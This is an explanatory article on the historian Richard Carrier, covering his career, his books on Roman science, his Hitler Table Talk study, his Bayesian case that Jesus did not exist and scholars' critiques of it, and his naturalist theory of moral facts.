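# Richard Carrier: ancient historian, atheist author and commentator on AI

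## Who is Richard Carrier, and how did a historian of ancient science become a full-time atheist writer?

Richard Carrier (born 1969) is an American historian of the ancient world, a writer on philosophy and a full-time advocate of atheism. He has a doctorate from Columbia University but no university post. He is best known for arguing in *Proving History* (2012) and *On the Historicity of Jesus* (2014) that Jesus probably never existed. Very few specialists accept this argument.

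Carrier defends three philosophical and historical positions throughout the work. Metaphysical naturalism is the view that only the natural world exists, with no gods, spirits or other supernatural things. Mythicism is the view that Jesus was not a historical person but began as a mythical or heavenly figure. Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone believes about them. Moral realism is the reason people discuss this ancient historian's views on AI. Someone who thinks that moral truths exist without a God to issue them will eventually have to say whether a machine could find them, and Carrier's writing on AI grew out of moral philosophy rather than engineering. The nearest things to computing in Carrier's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) are a Coast Guard course in digital electronics and a library job that involved teaching people to scan and analyse texts.

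### From the Coast Guard to Columbia

Carrier is the main source for his own early history, which he told in the essay *From Taoist to Infidel* (2001). He grew up around a liberal Methodist church where the Sunday school mixed Bible stories with other fables and nobody mentioned hell. As a teenager, he came across the *Tao Te Ching*, the founding text of Taoism, while looking for a dictionary in a bookshop, and became in his own words a "True Believer". He later compiled a personal version of the book from his favourite translations and took it to boot camp. Carrier insists in the essay that Christianity had never been a religion for him, although the blurb for a later interview on an atheist website describes him as converting from Christianity to Taoism.

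According to his CV, Carrier did basic training in November 1990, attended sonar school in 1991 and was honourably discharged as a petty officer third class in 1992. The essay centres on two episodes from those years. One night on the flight deck of a cutter, after more than 36 hours without sleep, he had a mystical experience that felt completely real, in which he perceived the entire universe at once, with no gods or souls anywhere in it. His reading in the sciences later persuaded him that this and everything else he had experienced as a Taoist had a natural explanation. The other episode began when a Christian at sonar school kept telling him that he could not judge the Bible until he had read all of it. Carrier read it through, and when he finished the last page, alone in his room, he declared aloud that he was an atheist.

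The reasons he gives are largely moral: the massacres God commands, the acceptance of slavery, and the threat of damnation for unbelief. At least half of the essay is argument against the Bible, and Carrier wrote it about a decade after the events, when he was already an experienced polemicist, so it is better evidence of how he understands his past than of exactly what happened.

After about two years at Ventura College, a community college in California, Carrier took a BA in history at Berkeley in June 1997, with a minor in classical civilisation. He then earned three degrees at Columbia: an MA in 1998, an MPhil in 2000 and a PhD in ancient history in October 2008. He is a fellow of the Westar Institute, a research body on religion, whose profile, *Richard Carrier*, lists the same four degrees and calls him an independent scholar.

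His dissertation, "Attitudes Toward the Natural Philosopher in the Early Roman Empire", examines what people in the Roman world thought of natural philosophers, the nearest thing antiquity had to scientists, over the four centuries or so up to AD 313. In later disputes, both his critics and his admirers tend to argue from this doctorate. Carrier did not train as a New Testament scholar, but his MPhil fields at Columbia included Greco-Roman religion and historiography, so he was familiar with the world in which Christianity began.

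### The Secular Web and the blog

Carrier was already writing atheist essays as an undergraduate. Internet Infidels' author page, *Richard Carrier*, has essays by him from 1995 onwards. Internet Infidels is a nonprofit organisation that runs the Secular Web, a large online library of writing critical of religion. Its two founders, Jeffery Jay Lowder and Brett Lemoine, set up the site at Texas A&M University in 1995, according to Internet Infidels' *Who We Are*. The organisation defines itself by naturalism and treats atheism as a consequence of it, because atheism rejects only one kind of supernatural being. Carrier explained the position in similar terms in *Defining Our Mission* (2002), writing that nature needs nothing outside itself to account for it and that every explanation eventually ends at the way the universe is.

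The Secular Web's own pages suggest that Carrier edited the site for a shorter time than the 1996 to 2008 given in some summaries of his career. Internet Infidels' *Donald Morgan* describes him as "then Editor in Chief" in connection with an exchange that began in June 1999. By 2002 he had handed the job to Morgan and become editor emeritus, and in that year's mission essay he writes of the job in the past tense. He kept writing for the site, and a written debate on the apostle Paul's idea of resurrection is dated 2008, which may explain the longer span. He still sits on the advisory board, and Internet Infidels (2026) added a new podcast interview with him in August.

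The 2001 essay gives two motives for doing all this unpaid while studying for something else. Carrier was alarmed by Christian fundamentalism, which he says he had found merely comic until he learned what it was like outside his home town. He also remembered searching bookshops for anything about atheism and finding nothing. The resulting essays cover subjects as varied as Pascal's wager, abortion, entropy, the Koran's supposed predictions of modern physics and the odds against life arising by chance. One replaced an earlier piece in which he had doubted the Big Bang, and explains why he changed his mind. The essays became the basis of *Sense and Goodness without God* (2005), his full statement of a naturalist philosophy.

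Carrier then started a blog, which Lowder announced on 4 November 2006 in *Richard Carrier Launches Blog* (2006). He first hosted it on Google's free Blogger service, where in 2010 he urged readers to spend on philosophy the time that other people spend on religion. He then moved to Freethought Blogs, a network of atheist bloggers. His opening post there mentions that *Proving History* is due in April 2012, and several readers wish him a happy birthday in the comments, which puts the move at about 1 December 2011. The blog is now on his own site, richardcarrier.info.

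That first post also set rules for commenters. Comments had to be relevant and respond to things Carrier had actually said, and he would block people who persistently ignored his requests for evidence. He would not delete comments just for disagreeing with him. He has kept the final say, though, and his posts are not refereed. Carrier has also published in refereed journals, so it is worth checking whether a particular claim appeared in a journal or on the blog.

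### A living without a university post

Carrier's last job at Columbia, as a library assistant, ended in 2003, five years before he received his doctorate. His CV lists no university employment after that. It lists independent lecturing since 2003, as well as lecturing for the online institute of the Center for Inquiry, a secularist organisation, from 2011 to 2013 and for Partners for Secular Activism from 2014 to 2019. In *Publicity*, Carrier tells the press that he now teaches monthly courses through his own website and takes bookings for talks.

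Carrier also earns money from his many books. He self-published *Sense and Goodness without God* through AuthorHouse and *Not the Impossible Faith* (2009) through Lulu. Prometheus, a trade press, published *Proving History*, and Sheffield Phoenix, an academic press in biblical studies, published *On the Historicity of Jesus*. Some readers support him directly as patrons, and he lets their comments skip the moderation queue. In *About Dr. Carrier*, he also mentions consulting on a phone app.

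Readers have also paid for Carrier's research. He at first regarded the nonexistence of Jesus as a fringe theory not worth a scholar's time, but readers asked him to investigate it properly and raised the money. Such funding frees a historian from the opinion of a department but ties his income to an audience that mostly likes his conclusions. That is a reason to check his research carefully, but it doesn't refute it. A professor at a seminary with a statement of faith faces similar pressure in the opposite direction.

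### Science under the Romans

Carrier's most conventional scholarship, two books that came out of his dissertation, is not directly about Jesus. *Science Education in the Early Roman Empire* (2016) is about how much science a Roman could learn, and from whom. It traces the path a pupil could take from basic literacy and arithmetic, through the general curriculum that the Greeks called *enkyklios paideia*, to rhetoric and then to advanced study in philosophy or a specialism such as medicine. Carrier considers how wealth, sex and status affected who could enter each stage. He also looks at public support, such as libraries and endowed teaching posts, and compares pagan attitudes to this learning with Jewish and Christian ones.

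*The Scientist in the Early Roman Empire* (2017) is nearly three times as long and more ambitious. It covers who investigated nature, who paid them, and whether they made progress. Carrier argues that research continued and advanced under Roman rule, and that some Christian authors and institutions later devalued it. This thesis is useful to an atheist writer because Christian apologists often credit their religion with making modern science possible, a claim that is much less persuasive if Roman science was already doing well before the empire became Christian. Carrier had attacked the same claim in a 2010 chapter, "Christianity Was Not Responsible for Modern Science".

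Reviewers in specialist journals had reservations about both books. In *History of Education*, Michiel Meeusen found the survey of schooling informative but complained of "whiggism" in its treatment of ancient science, the habit of telling history as progress towards the present and judging the past by how close it came. Cristian Tolsa reviewed the second book in *Isis*, the main journal in the history of science. Tolsa thought the discussion of scientific development under Rome was useful, but called parts of the framework reductionist and found "serious anachronisms" in it. Russell Lawson, also in *Isis*, judged the shorter book worth reading but "hurried, a bit off-the-cuff".

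Meeusen's complaint is similar to Tolsa's. A historian who wants to show that ancient science progressed needs some measure of progress, and the obvious one is modern science, which the Romans didn't know. Carrier could fairly reply that without any such measure, no one can ask whether ancient science progressed. The objection still applies to the word "scientist", which invites readers to picture a profession and a method that may not have existed in that form. Even so, the books aren't fringe work. The reviewers treated them as flawed contributions to a real field, which is a warmer reception than the books on Jesus have had.

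Carrier's CV also lists a 2004 paper in *Biology and Philosophy* on probability arguments against a natural origin of life, and an article in *Skeptical Inquirer* that debunks a claim that ancient coins carry microscopic lettering.

### Hitler's *Table Talk*

Carrier's most influential article outside ancient history is probably "Hitler's *Table Talk*: Troubling Finds", published in *German Studies Review* in October 2003. *Table Talk* is the English title of a collection of Hitler's wartime monologues, written down by men in his entourage. It contains some ferocious remarks about Christianity, and people arguing over whether Hitler was a Christian quote it constantly.

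Working with Reinhold Mittschang, Carrier compared the English and French versions with the German editions of Henry Picker and Werner Jochmann, and with a surviving fragment of the notes in the Library of Congress. He also made new translations of twelve passages from the German. He concluded that the 1953 English text was translated from François Genoud's French version, that both were "entirely untrustworthy", and that Genoud had apparently doctored passages to make Hitler sound more hostile to Christianity. In Carrier's reading, Hitler in the German text insults Catholicism as a bigoted Protestant might, and keeps an abstract belief in God.

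Gerhard Weinberg, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, wrote in a foreword to a new edition of *Table Talk* that Carrier had shown that the English version derives from Genoud's French and not from either of the German texts. The finding is solid and matters to anyone who quotes the English version.

Historians have been much less willing to join Carrier in using these translation problems to revise the accepted view of Hitler's attitude to Christianity. Richard Steigmann-Gall, who has himself argued that many leading Nazis thought of their movement as Christian, acknowledges the problems but presumes that the text is authentic and rejects the proposal to discard the English translation. Nathan Johnstone's objection is more damaging. He counts 42 relevant comments in *Table Talk*, and Carrier claims to show misrepresentation in four of them without discussing the others. Four bad passages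 are a good reason to distrust a translator, but to learn what Hitler thought about Christianity, one would have to check the other 38 in German as well.

### Debates and Atheism Plus

Carrier has taken part in public debates as part of his work for more than twenty years. In April 2004 he debated the resurrection with the Christian scholar Michael Licona at UCLA, before a crowd that Internet Infidels put at 500. He has defended abortion rights in a written exchange with Jennifer Roth, a fellow atheist, and naturalism against both Christian and Muslim opponents. His best-known opponent was the philosopher William Lane Craig, probably the most practised Christian debater in America, whom he debated in Missouri in March 2009. Carrier had wanted to debate the reliability of the Gospels separately first. Afterwards he admitted that Craig had made arguments faster than he could answer them.

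A stranger quarrel concerned Antony Flew, an English philosopher famous for his atheism who came to believe in a creator late in life. Carrier had corresponded with Flew and reported on his change of mind for the Secular Web. When Flew's book *There Is a God* appeared in 2007, Carrier argued that the co-author, Roy Varghese, had written most of it and had misrepresented Flew. In a reply through the publisher that didn't name Carrier, Flew confirmed that Varghese had done the actual writing, because Flew was 84, but contradicted the more serious charge by saying that the opinions were exactly his own.

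The sharpest dispute among atheists came in 2012 over Atheism Plus, the blogger Jen McCreight's proposal that organised atheism should also commit itself to social justice. Carrier supported it enthusiastically and defended it the next year in a humanist journal article, "Atheism…Plus What?". The atheist philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accused him of radicalising the idea and of intolerance towards people who disagreed, and quoted McCreight criticising Carrier too.

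## What did Carrier argue about Jesus, and how have scholars judged it?

Carrier came to mythicism through *The Jesus Puzzle* (1999), in which the Canadian writer Earl Doherty argued that the Christ of Paul's letters was a heavenly being whom later Christians turned into a man from Galilee. Carrier had thought that Jesus existed, but in a 2002 review of the book he concluded that, until someone advanced a better theory of a historical Jesus, it was somewhat more likely than not that Jesus had never existed. By late 2005 he thought this very probable. His reader-funded research took six years, "essentially full time" by his account, and produced two books. *Proving History* is about method, and *On the Historicity of Jesus* applies that method. He revised the second book in 2023.

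### *Proving History* and Bayes's theorem

Scholars have long tried to identify the true parts of the Gospels using rules of thumb called criteria of authenticity. Under the criterion of embarrassment, a story that made the early church uncomfortable is probably true, because nobody would have invented it. Under the criterion of multiple attestation, a story is more credible if it appears in several sources.

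Carrier argues in *Proving History* that these criteria either fail or work only when a historian adds premises they leave out. Religious people do invent embarrassing stories, and Carrier's favourite example is the cult of Attis, whose god castrated himself. Jesus calling Peter "Satan" sounds like an awkward memory, but Mark portrays the disciples badly throughout his Gospel and had a literary reason to write the scene. Multiple attestation fails if the sources copied each other, as Matthew and Luke copied Mark. Chris Keith and Anthony Le Donne, neither of whom is a mythicist, also edited a volume against the criteria in the year *Proving History* came out.

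Carrier's replacement is Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(h|e) / P(not-h|e) = [P(h) / P(not-h)] × [P(e|h) / P(e|not-h)]

Here h is the hypothesis that Jesus existed and e is the evidence. The prior odds are the odds of h against its rival before anyone weighs e. The likelihood ratio is how likely e is if h is true, divided by how likely it is if h is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of 1 in 3, because there is one chance for and two against.

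Carrier gives an imaginary case in which the prior odds that Jesus existed are 1 to 2, and someone finds an early letter that is five times more likely to exist if Jesus existed than if he didn't. The letter raises the odds to 5 to 2, a probability of about 71%, so good evidence can outweigh a low prior.

*Proving History* argues more broadly that all sound historical reasoning already has this form. A historian who says that a document supports a conclusion implies that the document would be more surprising if the conclusion were false. Writing down numbers, even rough ones, lets other people see which assumption to challenge.

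The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who had argued before Carrier that historians use Bayesian reasoning, reviewed *Proving History* in *History and Theory* in 2016. Tucker accepted the Bayesian approach and granted that the Gospels are awkward evidence, since they agree only where they are not independent. But he criticized Carrier for concentrating on hypotheses about Jesus and neglecting how information passed from source to source, which historians can study to find reliable material. In a running list of replies to critics, Carrier says that Tucker often misses the point but "affirms [the book's] thesis". Someone can accept all of the book's claims about logic and still think that Jesus existed.

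### Two minimal hypotheses

*On the Historicity of Jesus* compares two theories, each reduced to its minimum claims because every extra detail makes a theory less probable. Minimal historicity requires only that a man called Jesus had followers who continued as a movement after his death, that some of them said the authorities had executed him, and that some soon worshipped him as a god or demigod. It doesn't require that John baptised him or that he preached on a mountain.

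Minimal mythicism is a simplified version of Doherty's theory. It holds that the first Christians believed in a celestial Jesus who communicated only through visions and scripture, and who took on a body, died and rose again in a supernatural realm. In this theory, later Christians wrote stories that set him on earth, and Christians after them took the stories as history. Carrier ignores other theories of a non-existent Jesus, such as a Roman government hoax, because he considers them too improbable to affect his probability calculations.

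In the account Carrier (2014) gives in *Why We Might Have Reason for Doubt*, Satan and his demons kill Jesus in the lower heavens, and his death atones for Israel's sins without any need for the Temple. Carrier's main parallel is the Egyptian god Osiris. According to Plutarch, public stories presented Osiris as an ancient king, while initiates learned that he died and rose in the heavens. Carrier also relies on Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of Paul's time. Philo described a firstborn son of God and agent of creation, and connected this being with a passage in Zechariah that includes the name Jesus.

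*Jesus from Outer Space* (2020) is a shorter version for general readers. In the article *Jesus from Outer Space?*, Carrier (2020) defended the book's title as a translation, because the ancients placed "the heavens" physically above the earth, among the moon and planets. In the book, he also answers the common claim that the evidence for Jesus is as good as the evidence for Spartacus or Julius Caesar.

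### The prior from the hero class

Carrier sets a prior probability by asking how often figures like Jesus turn out to have existed. He needs a group that closely resembles Jesus and has enough members to count, so he uses the Rank-Raglan hero class. The British folklorist Lord Raglan published a list of 22 features of hero stories in 1934, after the psychoanalyst Otto Rank had drawn up a similar pattern. Raglan's hero escapes an attempt on his life at birth, becomes king, makes laws, loses favour and dies mysteriously, often on a hill.

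Carrier counts fifteen ancient figures who score more than half the points, including Jesus, Oedipus, Moses, Theseus, Romulus, Hercules and Osiris. He gives Jesus 20 points based on Matthew's Gospel and 14 based on Mark's. He doubts that any of the other fourteen existed, but his most generous estimate supposes that about four did and puts the prior probability that Jesus existed at 1 in 3. His lower estimate is about 1 in 16.

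### Working through the upper figure

Carrier then weighs the evidence twice, first as favourably to historicity as he thinks reasonable and then as favourably to myth. The first weighing gives the upper figure. A ratio below 1 counts against a historical Jesus.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability Jesus existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 0.50 to 1 | 33% |
| Sources outside the Bible | 4/5 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 4/5 = 0.46 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% |
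| Acts | 9/10 × 4/5 = 0.72 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |
| Gospels | 1 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |
| Epistles, against | 4/5 × 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.36 | 0.06 to 1 | 6% |
| Epistles, for | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |

The first row of evidence includes a Christian tradition that dated Jesus a century too early and odd omissions in 1 Clement, an early letter. In Acts, Pilate and the family of Jesus disappear from the story once the church begins preaching publicly, and Paul's trial speeches never mention Jesus as a man the Romans had recently executed. Carrier gives the Gospels a score of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, because he has already used them to set the prior and can't count them twice.

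The Epistles matter most in Carrier's argument. He counts three omissions as evidence against a historical Jesus. Paul mentions nothing Jesus did in life apart from dying, other early letters lack a clearly earthly Jesus, and hymns and creeds leave out his ministry. Carrier counts three of Paul's phrases as evidence in favour. Paul writes that Jesus came "from a woman" and from the seed of David, and that Paul knew "brothers of the Lord". Carrier treats each phrase as twice as likely if Jesus existed, which he considers too generous.

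Carrier's own estimate of the probability that Jesus existed, which uses his less generous set of numbers, is much lower. The blogger Neil Godfrey (2024) quotes it as "less than 1 in 12,000" in *Jesus Mythicism and Historical Knowledge, Part 1*. The book's range is therefore from about 1 in 12,000 to the familiar figure of about 1 in 3, which is the most Carrier will concede.

On the generous reading, the ratios in the table multiply to 0.96, so the evidence hardly changes the probability. A reader who starts at 50% and accepts all of Carrier's ratios ends at 49%. The “top of the range” result therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. The evidence matters far more at the bottom of the range, where moving from 1 in 16 to 1 in 12,000 requires a combined ratio of about 800 to 1 against.

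The upper figure is also sensitive to small changes. If "brothers of the Lord" is five times as likely if Jesus existed, rather than twice as likely, the figure rises to 54%. Multiplying the silences is also risky because they may share a cause. Early Christian letter-writers may have cared about the risen Christ and taken the earthly one for granted. Carrier tries to count only what each silence adds, but if that habit explains the silence in 1 Clement and the three in the Epistles, counting only the strongest of the four gives a total of about 50%.

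### Paul, Philo and a Jesus who never came to earth

Specialists overwhelmingly reject Carrier's conclusion, and he acknowledges in the book that the consensus is that Jesus existed. The longest early response was Daniel Gullotta's 37-page article in the *Journal for the Study of the Historical Jesus* in 2017. Gullotta found the theory "problematic and unpersuasive". He argued that Carrier relies on strained readings of the sources, and that there is no evidence that any early Christians believed in a Jesus who was only heavenly. He also called the book "a rigorous and thorough academic treatise", a phrase Carrier quotes, and expected it to become the standard statement of mythicism.

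In 2017 Larry Hurtado, a historian of early Christianity at Edinburgh, pointed out that Philo never mentions an archangel called Jesus. Philo quotes a line from Zechariah about a man named "Rising" and applies it to his heavenly being, but in the surrounding passage of Zechariah, Jesus is the name of a high priest. Carrier replies that the passage identifies the priest with "Rising", so readers who knew it would have made the connection. That is possible, but it is an inference about what Philo's readers noticed, and the theory would be much stronger if some Jewish text called the angel Jesus.

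Carrier's use of the *Ascension of Isaiah*, an early Christian work in which Christ descends through the heavens, has a similar weakness. The religion scholar M. David Litwa dates the work to the second century and objects that Carrier has no basis for thinking Paul could have known it. Litwa also rejects Carrier's view that its references to a birth on earth and a crucifixion in Jerusalem are later additions. Carrier reconstructs an earlier version in which Jesus dies in the sky, but he gives the work very little weight in his probability calculation. On its own, this evidence would be 95% as likely if Jesus existed as if he were a myth.

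The most direct evidence is in Paul's letters, written some twenty years after the supposed crucifixion. Simon Gathercole, a New Testament scholar at Cambridge, argued in 2018 that Paul assumes in the undisputed letters that Jesus was a human being with a birth, ancestry and family. Hurtado agreed. Carrier argues that the woman who bears Jesus in Galatians belongs to an allegory, that God could have made Jesus's body directly from David's seed, and that the "brothers of the Lord" are baptised Christians, whom Paul elsewhere treats as adopted sons of God.

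Each of these readings is possible, but Carrier needs all three to be correct. His reading of "brothers of the Lord" is the hardest to defend. Paul uses the phrase to identify James when describing his own visit to Jerusalem, and elsewhere lists the Lord's brothers alongside the apostles and Cephas, who were also baptised Christians. Carrier takes the phrase to mean Christians who were not apostles. An ordinary reader would more naturally think of relatives, and a ratio of two to one seems too low to reflect that.

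Carrier generally replies that his critics attack arguments he never made. In the 2020 article he says that neither Gullotta nor Gathercole describes his case correctly, and in his running list he says that Litwa "didn't really read the book". Some of this may be fair, but Gathercole's article is about the meaning of Paul's phrases, which is central to Carrier's case. A commenter with a philosophy doctorate, who found Carrier's arguments extremely convincing, begged him to change his tone because readers would judge the ideas by the insults.

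In *Did Jesus Die in Outer Space?*, a 2014 review for The Bible and Interpretation, the New Testament scholar James McGrath welcomed a serious mythicist book but defended the consensus. Carrier argues that some Jews already expected a messiah who would die. McGrath pointed out that such a belief could equally have led a real man to get himself handed over to the authorities. In a post written after his 2025 book, Carrier now says the point favors neither theory, because it is equally expected on both.

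### Are Raglan heroes really mythical?

If Carrier's upper figure depends on the prior, the hero class behind that prior has to be sound. Litwa thinks Carrier forces the similarities and that the pattern leaves out major parts of Jesus's life. McGrath objects that kings get several points simply for being kings. Tsar Nicholas II scores high, while the fictional Harry Potter scores lower.

In *Mytho-Historical Heroes*, Kamil Gregor and Chrissy Hansen found that scholars' total scores for Jesus range from 4 to 20. Gullotta gives him 8 or 9 based on Matthew, and Hansen gives him 11, both too low to place him in the class. Gregor and Hansen also found that Carrier applied one item inconsistently. Raglan's wording is an attempt to kill the hero "at birth", but Carrier changed it to "when he is a baby", which allows Herod's massacre at Bethlehem to count. He gave the point to the biblical Joseph,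 whose brothers attacked him at 17, but not to the historical king Mithridates, because the attempts on his life did not come at birth. Carrier has since acknowledged this inconsistency.

Carrier had said that no historical person of the ancient Mediterranean scored above twelve. Gregor and Hansen scored historical people as loosely as Raglan and Carrier scored mythical ones, and found 33 with at least twelve points. In 2025, Hansen's *Raglan Heroes in the Historia Augusta* added fifteen more, mostly Roman emperors. Some of the points are very easy to earn, and Commodus gets the one for dying on a hilltop because he died in the palace on the Palatine. Anyone who rejects such loose scoring for Commodus should also reject it for Theseus.

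Carrier answers that emperors differ from Jesus because they appear in ordinary political records, while Jesus first appears as a worshipped saviour. He also argues that the Raglan list is only a proxy for "heavily mythologised heroes", and that any similar group would give much the same result. The first answer is reasonable. The second concedes a lot, because Carrier chose the Raglan class for being clearly defined and countable. If its members must also be heavily mythologised, someone has to define how to test for that and count again.

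The sample is also small. After the 2025 book came out, a reader of Carrier's blog pointed out that his margins left out ordinary sampling error. If seven of seventeen heroes were historical, a 99% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 17% to 70%. Carrier replied that he works nearer to 90% confidence. Even at 90%, the 2025 book's count, which the reader gives as five in seventeen, is consistent with a true rate of almost half.

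The most radical revision, by Gregor, Brian Blais and Hansen, appeared in the *Journal of Early Christian History* in 2025. They changed the reference class to account for when a story is set. Carrier's heroes mostly belong to a remote legendary age, whereas the Gospels were set within living memory. Historical people are far more common among figures whose stories take place after about the tenth century BC, so the prior probability that Jesus existed rises from at most 33% to 99%. With that prior, the final probability is also about 99% using Carrier's generous ratios but roughly 11% using his harshest, so changing the prior does not by itself settle the dispute.

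In his post on the remaining objections, Carrier answers the argument from dates by saying that storytellers place a founder at the time they think the thing he founded began. By this reasoning, Romulus had to live when Rome began, and Jesus in the 30s, when the cult started. Carrier adds modern cases of quick invention, such as Ned Ludd, the imaginary leader of the Luddites, and John Frum, the saviour figure of a Pacific cargo cult. His best example comes from the Gospels, where within about forty years the risen Jesus of Paul's visions had become a man who ate with his disciples.

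These cases show that people can invent a recent founder quickly, but not how often they did so in antiquity, which is what a prior is supposed to measure. Carrier insists that a historian may not ignore relevant information when choosing a reference class. The Gospels' recent setting is relevant too, and he needs a better reason for leaving it out. Even so, both the 99% and 33% figures depend on whom one chooses to include.

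### *The Obsolete Paradigm*

Carrier updated his case in *The Obsolete Paradigm of a Historical Jesus* (2025), which lowers his upper estimate of the prior probability that Jesus existed to 1 in 4. The first reviews came from friendly blogs. Skeptic Ink's review, also titled *The Obsolete Paradigm of a Historical Jesus* (2025), calls the book the decade's "must-read book" on the question. Secular Frontier's *EVALUATION* (2025), on a blog hosted by Internet Infidels, praises the method as "not radical at all" and compares it to a teacher justifying a grade with a rubric instead of gut feeling. This is fair to the method, which Tucker had also accepted, but it leaves open whether Carrier has applied the method correctly.

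Carrier has some qualified allies. Raphael Lataster, a scholar of religion, defended agnosticism about Jesus' existence in a 2019 book from the academic publisher Brill. In *Questioning Jesus' Historicity*, an article for The Bible and Interpretation, he called outright denial "quite fair". Carrier now counts nearly fifty experts who take doubt about Jesus' existence seriously, though he says some of them still think Jesus probably existed.

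## What is Carrier's case that moral facts exist without God?

Carrier's 2005 book *Sense and Goodness without God* grew out of his Secular Web essays. It covers how people know things and what exists, then ethics, beauty and politics.

Its account of the mind is physicalist, meaning that a mind is something a working brain does and there is no soul. Critics often object that creatures who are only atoms couldn't have thoughts or duties. Carrier calls this the *modo hoc* ("just this") fallacy, and he returned to it in comments under *That the Evidence Points to God (X)*, an entry by the Christian historian Wallace Marshall in a debate on Carrier's blog. A car is only matter and energy, and most matter and energy can't transport anyone, but a car can because of how its parts fit together. Similarly, a cloud of space dust contains no moral facts, but if the dust becomes a society of conscious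 beings, there are facts about how they ought to treat each other.

The part on ethics runs to almost sixty pages. Following Aristotle, Carrier argues that people have one core value, happiness, and that all their other values derive from it. He defended this "goal theory" more formally in "Moral Facts Naturally Exist (and Science Could Find Them)", a chapter in the 2011 collection *The End of Christianity*. Carrier says four philosophy professors reviewed the chapter.

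Carrier makes his largest claim in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025), a paper in the journal *Religions*. He argues that moral facts exist wherever there are rational agents, so God could not be their source. The philosopher James Sterba had invited several atheists, including Carrier, to write on ethics without God, according to Debunking Christianity's *Richard Carrier, David Kyle Johnson, and I, Oh My!* (2025).

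### The argument in steps

Put together, the chapter and the paper give this argument:

1. Moral facts are the true imperatives that override all others. If you ought to do something else instead, it isn't true that you ought to follow the supposed moral rule.
2. Every true imperative is a hypothetical imperative, an "ought" that depends on a goal, such as "if you want to be healthy, you ought to exercise". Without a goal, nobody has a reason to obey.
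3. Every rational agent has at least one goal, which is to be rational. That goal leads to others, starting with finding out what is worth wanting.
4. So some imperatives are true for every rational agent, and some of these override the rest. By the definition in step 1, they are moral facts.
5. What they tell an agent to do depends on what the agent would want and what each action would cause. Both are facts about the natural world, so people can discover them.

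In Carrier's unusual account of the word "ought", saying that you ought to do something means that you would do it if you knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Nicholas Clarke (2019), in *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality*, a London doctoral thesis defending goal theory, quotes the version in the 2011 chapter. In that version, you ought to do something if, when rational and sufficiently informed, you would want the outcome of doing it more than the outcome of not doing it. A surgeon ought to sterilise her instruments because she wants her patient to live, and Carrier thinks "you ought not to steal" works the same way but depends on a more important goal.

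Immanuel Kant disagreed with the second step. He held that moral commands are categorical, meaning they bind people whatever their goals. Carrier replies that when Kant had to explain why anyone would want to obey, he appealed to a person's wish for greater inner worth, which is itself a goal.

A reader of the blog questioned the third step, because rationality seems to be a method rather than a goal. Carrier answered that anyone who wants anything needs to be rational to get it reliably. He also explores this idea in a thought experiment about a computer that works out its own values. His answer makes rationality useful to everyone, but it doesn't establish which goals they should use it to pursue.

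Marshall objects to the whole approach. He says that "You ought to leave now if you want to get home before dark" is advice, whereas a moral "ought" has to bind people whatever they want. Carrier replies that theists also have to give people a reason to obey, and that heaven, hell and damage to the soul are all appeals to self-interest. This is a good answer to a theist who relies on reward and punishment, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that another person's pain is a reason to stop hurting them, whether or not you care.

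Carrier also uses a version of Plato's Euthyphro dilemma. Either God's nature is good merely because it is God's, in which case a cruel God's cruelty would be good, or it is good for some other reason, which would hold without God. God could still tell people what the moral facts are, or change some of them by changing physics. Carrier says murder would no longer be wrong, for example, if everyone who was killed immediately rose again in perfect health. But God could not make it rational to cause unnecessary harm.

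### Objective, but perhaps not universal

Carrier uses "objective" to mean true whatever anyone thinks, and "universal" to mean true for everyone. For example, it is an objective fact that peanuts are dangerous for some people, but they aren't dangerous for everyone. In the comments under his announcement of the 2025 paper, Carrier says that its thesis would hold even if different moral facts were true for each individual. Clarke accordingly calls goal theory "in principle a realist version of moral relativism".

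Neither of them expects people to differ much in practice. People belong to one species and need food, safety and company, although they may want different jobs and friends. Carrier also imagines ants that evolved into rational beings. Because of their relationship to their queen, they might have no use for human ideas of individual liberty, but ants and people could understand this difference and negotiate. If the ants could survive only by eating people, and no bargain were possible, he accepts that total war would be the only rational response.

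The paper's title therefore means only that every rational agent has something it ought most to do, not that the same detailed rules hold in every universe. Carrier does suggest that some principles are universal, such as avoiding unnecessary harm, and that all the virtues may come down to reasonableness, compassion and honesty. But he calls these "working examples" and says he hasn't proved what is moral.

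### Why would honesty pay?

Carrier's first reason for expecting these virtues comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperated, each scored 3 points, and if both cheated, each scored 1. If only one cheated, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Over three rounds against tit for tat, a program that always cheats scores 7 (5, then 1, then 1), while one that always cooperates scores 9.

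But strict tit for tat can trap players in endless feuds, and players who always forgive are likely to be exploited. Carrier recommends cooperating at first, punishing cheats, sometimes forgiving them, and refusing to cooperate with repeat offenders. He thinks that people with habits of honesty, compassion and reasonableness will follow this strategy most reliably.

Carrier goes too far when he says computer models show this to be best in "all possible systems". Axelrod stressed that no strategy is best against every opponent, and that cooperation depends on the players having a good chance of meeting again. In a single round, cheating scores more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

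Carrier's other reason is self-regard. If you become the kind of person you hate, consistency requires you to hate yourself, while becoming someone you admire lets you be content. You could avoid hating yourself by deceiving yourself, but then your contentment would depend on false beliefs, and Carrier argues that no moral truth can follow from those.

Suppose Anna, a bookkeeper, can overcharge a client by $2,000 and knows nobody will ever find out. Game theory gives her little reason to be honest. A client who never learns about the cheating can't retaliate, so in Axelrod's game Anna would score 5 every time, or 15 after three rounds. Carrier could reply that people who feel safe often get caught, and that a habit of honesty does better on average than judging each case separately. That is sensible advice for real bookkeepers, but it doesn't apply to Anna, who knows she won't be caught.

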